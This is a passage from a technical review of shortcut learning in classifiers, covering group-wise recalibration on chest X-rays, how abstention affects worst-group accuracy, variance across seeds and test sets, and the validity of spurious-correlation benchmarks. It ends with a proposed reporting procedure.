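| MedSigLIP | ERM | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| | DFR | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| MedImageInsight | ERM | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
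| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| | DFR | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Recalibration raised the DenseNet's misaligned AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 but lowered its aligned AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73, as expected when the drain no longer helps prediction. The paper's discussion says that both rose to 0.73, which contradicts its own results.

A rough calculation supports the calibration argument. Suppose the visible signs of disease alone give an AUROC of 0.73, and disease is present in 75% of cases with a drain and 25% of cases without one. If the evidence from those signs is normally distributed, a perfectly calibrated classifier that also uses drain status has an aligned AUROC of 0.99 and a misaligned AUROC of 0.12. The DenseNet could therefore have produced its extreme figures even if it used signs of disease in the lung.

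The method requires the shortcut value at prediction time, because each group has its own correction. DFR normally predicts without it, but still scored lower when given the same recalibration. Where nobody records drains, a detector could supply the value, but the one that Kina and Petersen trained to label CheXpert had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 images. They also propose a training penalty that brings the groups' average scores together within each disease class. This penalty needs no drain label at prediction time, and it scored 0.83 on MedImageInsight, slightly better than recalibration.

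Beta calibration preserves the order within each group, so the AUROC gain comes only from how patients with drains are ranked against patients without them. A doctor who looks only at patients without a drain, whose collapsed lung may still be untreated, gets the same ranking as before. Recalibration helps when both groups are ranked on one list. The new probabilities are correct only where the disease is equally common in both groups. A hospital where prevalence differs between them should keep probabilities calibrated to each group's actual prevalence.

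With 25 images on each side of a comparison, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. The spread over ten training runs does not include this error if the runs share their test images. The DenseNet's improvement is far too large for this error to explain, but the error might explain the smaller differences between methods. For both frozen encoders, the misaligned AUROC was higher than the aligned one after recalibration. Recalibration may have overcorrected for the drain, or the four sets of 25 images may not have been equally difficult.

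### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A model can also abstain, passing its least confident cases to a person. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves that if a model's probabilities are calibrated and it predicts only when it is at least 90% confident, it will be right at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over all the cases the model keeps, so it can hold even when most of the confident predictions for one group are wrong.

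*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on ERM models for the four standard benchmarks and a set of chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. Worst-group accuracy, however, fell on CelebA, and it rose at some confidence levels and fell at others on Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-rays. On MultiNLI it rose from 65% to 75% when the model made predictions for half of the cases, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

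Their explanation uses a signed confidence, or margin, which is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins and $\tau$ the confidence required, accuracy on the remaining cases is

$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

Jones and colleagues studied groups whose margins follow a common type of symmetric distribution, such as the normal. They proved that a group's accuracy on predictions with confidence of at least $\tau$ rises steadily with $\tau$ if its accuracy on all predictions is above 50%, and falls steadily if it is below. For a group whose margins are normal with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, requiring a confidence of at least 1 raises accuracy from 93% to 99%. If the mean is −0.25 instead, the same requirement lowers accuracy from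 40% to 32%, because a larger share of the group's wrong predictions than of its right ones meets the threshold.

Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a reference that abstained on the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but chose them without regard to group. The models did worse than this reference on the worst group. Group DRO models, which start with similar accuracy across groups, did much better, and their worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they abstained more. Surana's Group DRO model, however, became less accurate as it abstained more.

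Calibration alone cannot solve the problem for groups that depend on the label. A calibrated model that gives each of 1,000 men a 5% probability of being blond is 95% confident that each is not blond. A 90% confidence threshold therefore keeps all 1,000 predictions, which are correct for 95% of the men overall but wrong for all 50 blond men.

The main reply to Jones and colleagues concerns groups that are not defined by the label. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proved that abstention improves every group's performance if the model satisfies sufficiency, and used four datasets, including CelebA and CheXpert, to demonstrate a training method based on this result. Sufficiency means that, given the features the model extracts from an input, knowing the group does not help predict the label. Groups such as men and women can meet this condition,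 but blond men cannot, because membership of that group reveals the label. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, extended the result to numerical predictions, for which calibrating both the predicted mean and the predicted variance also guarantees the improvement.

The corrections in this section affect abstention differently. Temperature scaling cannot change which cases a two-class model is least confident about, because it keeps them in the same order. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about rescaling a language model's stated confidence. Removing a shift does change the order. A man with a 50% probability of being blond under the balanced CelebA model is among its least certain cases, but after correction the model is 98% confident that he is not blond. A user who wants a person to check possible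 blond men should refer the cases with corrected probabilities near the decision threshold, here 2%, instead of those near 50%.

Abstention rates also have to be fair across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a classifier with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, whose members then bear any delay or error in the human review. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) address this by adjusting an existing classifier's output to meet chosen limits on both abstention and group disparities. The adjustment needs only unlabelled data.

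## Variation across seeds and data splits

Many of the differences between the fixes compared so far are only one to three points, and most of the figures are averages over three to ten runs. Whether such a difference is real depends on how much the result would change if someone repeated the whole experiment. At least four parts of it would come out differently.

| Source of spread | What to repeat to see it |
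|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order of the base network | Train the whole network again with a new seed |
| The held-out examples | Draw a new held-out set and refit the last layer |
| Tuning on a small validation group | Draw a new validation set and choose the settings again |
| The finite test group | Collect new test images, or estimate the error from the group's size |

A published "±" usually covers only the variation between seeds.

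### The error of a finite test group

CelebA's test set has 180 blond men. If a classifier's true accuracy on such images is 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{180}}=0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval is therefore about nine points wide. Rerunning the training with new seeds does not reveal this error, because every run faces the same 180 men.

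To see what seeds do reveal, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of training runs that misclassify test image $i$, and $\bar\varepsilon$ the average of these shares over the $n$ images. If a run's errors on different images are independent, the squared standard error of one run splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon(1-\bar\varepsilon)}{n}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}_{\text{varies between seeds}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon)^2}_{\text{same for every seed}}.$$

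Suppose every run gets 153 of the 180 men right and 9 wrong, and the other 18 are borderline cases that half the runs get wrong. Average accuracy is then 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between seeds. Averaging over many seeds removes that variation, but not the standard deviation of 1.9 points that comes from which men happen to be in the test set.

Differences in accuracy between seeds are often just noise from borderline images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, close to the 0.145 expected if errors were independent across images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half, so choosing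 the best seed would have gained almost nothing on new images.

Jordan also found cases where seeds produce networks of different quality. After only four epochs, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected from independent errors, so real differences had a standard deviation of about 0.5. They also appeared when fine-tuning was unstable, as with BERT-large, and when the test data came from a different distribution. All three cases are relevant to shortcut fixes, which often stop training early and are evaluated on groups that are rare in training.

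### Why the minimum is biased

Measured worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. Suppose two groups each have a true accuracy of 90%, and each measurement is equally likely to be 88% or 92%. The lower of the two is 88% in three cases out of four, so the measured worst-group accuracy averages 89%, one point too low. With four groups at 90% and a standard error of 2.2 points in each, the average would be about 87.7%.

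The bias is largest when the groups have similar accuracies. An ERM network that scores 60% on blond men and 95% on everyone else has a clear worst group, so its measured worst-group accuracy is almost unbiased. If a fix brings all four groups to 90%, its measured worst-group accuracy is about 89.1%, even if only the blond men's accuracy is noisy. The measurement therefore slightly understates the gain from a fix that equalises the groups.

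The order of averaging matters for the same reason. If two groups score 88% and 92% in one run and the reverse in the next, taking the minimum in each run and then averaging gives 88%, but averaging each group across runs and then taking the minimum gives 90%.

Tuning creates the opposite bias, because it selects the setting with the highest validation score. Suppose 16 settings all have a true accuracy of 90% on blond men. With 182 validation images, as in CelebA, and independent measurement errors, the highest score would average 93.9%. The real bias is smaller, since all the settings are scored on the same images and their errors partly coincide. Scoring the selected setting on a separate test set removes this bias but does not correct a poor selection.

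Yang and colleagues fixed each method's settings before running three seeds, so their spreads exclude variation from tuning. Their comparison of stopping rules gives a rough idea of how large that variation is. When they stopped training on CelebA at the best worst-class accuracy, the shortfall relative to the ideal stopping point had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across models.

### Networks that differ only in their use of a shortcut

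The clearest evidence that seeds can differ in shortcut use comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the new classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data, and pairs of networks agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

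They then tested the networks on HANS, a test set in which certain shortcuts give the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all five kinds of example that break the word-overlap rule, it ranged from 5% to 55%. A user could not have told from the ordinary test scores how well a given network would do on HANS.

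*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a later paper on the same networks, describes a possible reason for such a wide range.

The 2023 paper cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the networks relying on word overlap and those using syntax lie in separate basins of the loss surface, with a region of higher loss between them. Small differences early in fine-tuning may therefore decide which kind of network a run produces.

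Three seeds are too few to describe a mixture of networks that learn the shortcut and networks that avoid it. If one seed in five avoided the shortcut, all three runs would learn it 51% of the time. A mean and standard deviation would also describe the mixture badly, because few networks might lie near the mean.

### Data order and the last few batches

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effect of initial weights from that of data order. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three tasks: predicting whether a Californian earns over $50,000, predicting whether a Californian is employed, and detecting smiles in CelebA photographs. For CelebA, they used features from a frozen ResNet-50 as inputs. They measured the average gap between men and women in true and false positive rates.

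For each task, they trained 50 networks with the same data order but different initial weights, and 50 with the same initial weights but different data orders. They tracked the gender gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated how closely the gaps in each pair of runs moved together.

| Task | Correlation, same data order | Correlation, same initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
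| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Data order accounted for nearly all the variation in the gap, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Predictions changed most for the rarest groups. In the income data, high-earning women were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their predicted class change at least once.

The most recent batches had the largest influence. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 networks from different runs and epochs and trained them all for one more epoch in the same order. The networks' gender gaps became nearly equal. Ending that epoch with batches that held equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as much as established fairness methods did, even though the epoch still used the original data. A gain measured only at the final checkpoint can therefore result from which batches happened to come last.

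The gender gaps over 200 epochs of one run had almost the same distribution as those at the end of 200 separate runs, with a maximum difference of 0.07 between the cumulative distributions. This suggests that plotting each group's accuracy over the last epochs of a single run would show much of this noise without any extra training. The plot could still miss differences like those between the BERT networks, since a single run may stay in one basin.

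Data order may not be the larger source of variation in larger networks. Jordan lists two studies in which initial weights affected individual predictions more than data order did, and one with the opposite result. In another study, changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much variation as changing the whole seed. Neither source adds variation to a last-layer refit if it fully solves a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on fixed features and examples, because that problem has only one best solution.

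### Reading the published spreads

The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds from Yang and colleagues, with full group labels. ECE is in percentage points.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, ECE | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 12.9 ± 1.7 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| JTT | 72.0 ± 0.3 | 9.0 ± 0.4 | 70.0 ± 10.2 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
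| Weighting | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 89.7 ± 0.2 | 7.9 ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 9.1 ± 2.2 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 8.0 ± 0.9 |
| DFR | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 7.1 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 8.9 ± 0.1 |

JTT's spread on CelebA is too large to be explained by noise from borderline images. With 180 men and an accuracy of 70%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 3.4 points, so the three networks must really have differed. JTT does not always vary this much. Its spread was 0.3 points on Waterbirds, and 1.5 on CelebA when the researchers tuned it without group labels.

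DFR's standard deviation of 0.1 points in worst-group accuracy cannot describe its accuracy on blond men. Classifying one more man correctly raises that accuracy by 0.56 points, so if three runs differ at all, their standard deviation is at least 0.26 points. A larger group must therefore have been the worst in at least one run. The uncertainty in DFR's accuracy on blond men is still more than two points.

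Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the measured value. Three runs are enough to distinguish JTT from DFR on CelebA, but not a spread of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

A small DFR spread could mean that the researchers refitted one base network several times. It could also mean that refitting removes differences between base networks, which would fit the earlier finding that seemingly different networks often have similar features. Weighting, which trains the whole network, also had a spread of only 0.2 points on CelebA, so a small spread does not prove that the researchers reused one network. A reader would need to check the code for the number of base networks.

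Elsewhere, DFR has been far less stable.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.7 ± 2.4% for DFR and 86.4 ± 1.0% for JTT on Waterbirds, the reverse of the CelebA pattern. DFR's standard deviation was 5.2 points on one version of Spawrious, a set of dog images with misleading backgrounds.

In the chest X-ray experiments of Kina and Petersen, DFR's fairness score with the DenseNet was 0.563 ± 0.101 over ten runs. If the scores are normally distributed, 95% of single runs would fall between about 0.37 and 0.76. A single run could have scored as low as ERM (0.37) or higher than the study's best method (0.73).

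This spread occurs even when the base network is fixed. With their two frozen encoders, DFR's standard deviation was 0.039 and 0.043, while ERM's was between 0.006 and 0.011. The extra variation must come from the refit, for example from the choice of balanced examples or from training the new classifier on so few of them. Averaging over several balanced subsets, as the original DFR does, reduces the variation due to subsampling but not the variation due to having one small held-out set.

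Calibration error can vary more or less than accuracy. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied seven times as much as its ECE, probably because blond men have little influence on a pooled ECE. With weighting on CelebA and Group DRO on Waterbirds, ECE varied more than worst-group accuracy. One reason is that rescaling all log-odds changes ECE without changing any decisions, so stable accuracy is not evidence that the probabilities are stable.

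### Which benchmarks agree

Even a precise result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how methods ranked on different datasets. In results published by Yang and colleagues, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

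Bell and colleagues proposed three tests of a benchmark. Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracies across groups, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar shortcut problem should rank methods similarly. To measure the shortcut problem, they trained one network by ERM and another with group weights, and compared the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst test group, given its inputs $X$:

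$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{weighted model})}{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{ERM model})}.$$

A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a great deal. In a check on Waterbirds, strengthening the link between background and bird type raised $K$.

The validity score in the table measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as their values of $K$ move apart, and a higher score is better.

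| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups under ERM (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

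ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on swapped backgrounds, failed all three tests, while MultiNLI failed only the last. Averaging MultiNLI scores with Waterbirds and CelebA scores, as many papers do, therefore mixes different problems. Bell and colleagues advise measuring $K$ on one's own data and trusting the benchmark with the closest value. This advice works best for strong shortcuts, because the benchmarks with $K$ near zero have low validity scores.

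Some of the disagreement over NICO++ may be noise. Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test images in each of the dataset's 360 combinations of object and setting. If every combination had a true accuracy of 85%, the lowest of so many small groups would still score around 70% or less by chance. Two methods also scored exactly 25.0% and 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images, so some groups must be smaller, and a method's rank can depend on a few images.

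Waterbirds passes all three tests but may be overused. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained and tested an ERM network on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and it scored 85.6% on its worst group. DFR, Group DRO and JTT all scored higher on the ordinary images, which Liu, Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. The comparison is weak evidence of overfitting, because balancing corrects for the rarity of waterbirds and their ERM network had no such correction.

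### A reporting procedure

A study with the following steps would let a reader judge both the size of a gain and its uncertainty.

1. Train at least five base networks, and preferably ten, with new initial weights and data orders. With ten runs, the true standard deviation is likely to lie between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured one.
2. Draw at least three held-out sets for each base network, and repeat the tuning for each draw. Report the spread between networks and between draws separately. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between networks and 1 point between draws. Fifteen refits of one network then have a standard error of 2.0 points, although treating them as independent runs would suggest 0.26. Three refits of each of five networks have a standard error of 0.9.
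3. Compare methods on the same base networks, data splits and test images, and report the differences. If method A alone is right about 12 of the 180 blond men and method B alone about 4, A leads by 4.4 points with a standard error of 2.2. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give about 3.2 when both are near 90%.
4. Report every group's accuracy, its number of test images and a 95% interval. For 162 correct out of 180, the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 84.7% to 93.6%. For the minimum, resample both the base networks and the test images within each group, and recalculate the worst-group accuracy each time. Naming the group of interest in advance avoids the bias of the minimum.
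5. State how many settings each method tried, which data chose among them and whether ERM had the same tuning budget. Keep the test set out of these choices.
6. Report calibration from the same runs, with an intercept and slope for each shortcut value and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show at that sample size. Give the results before and after any recalibration, since a correction fitted to one network may not suit the next.
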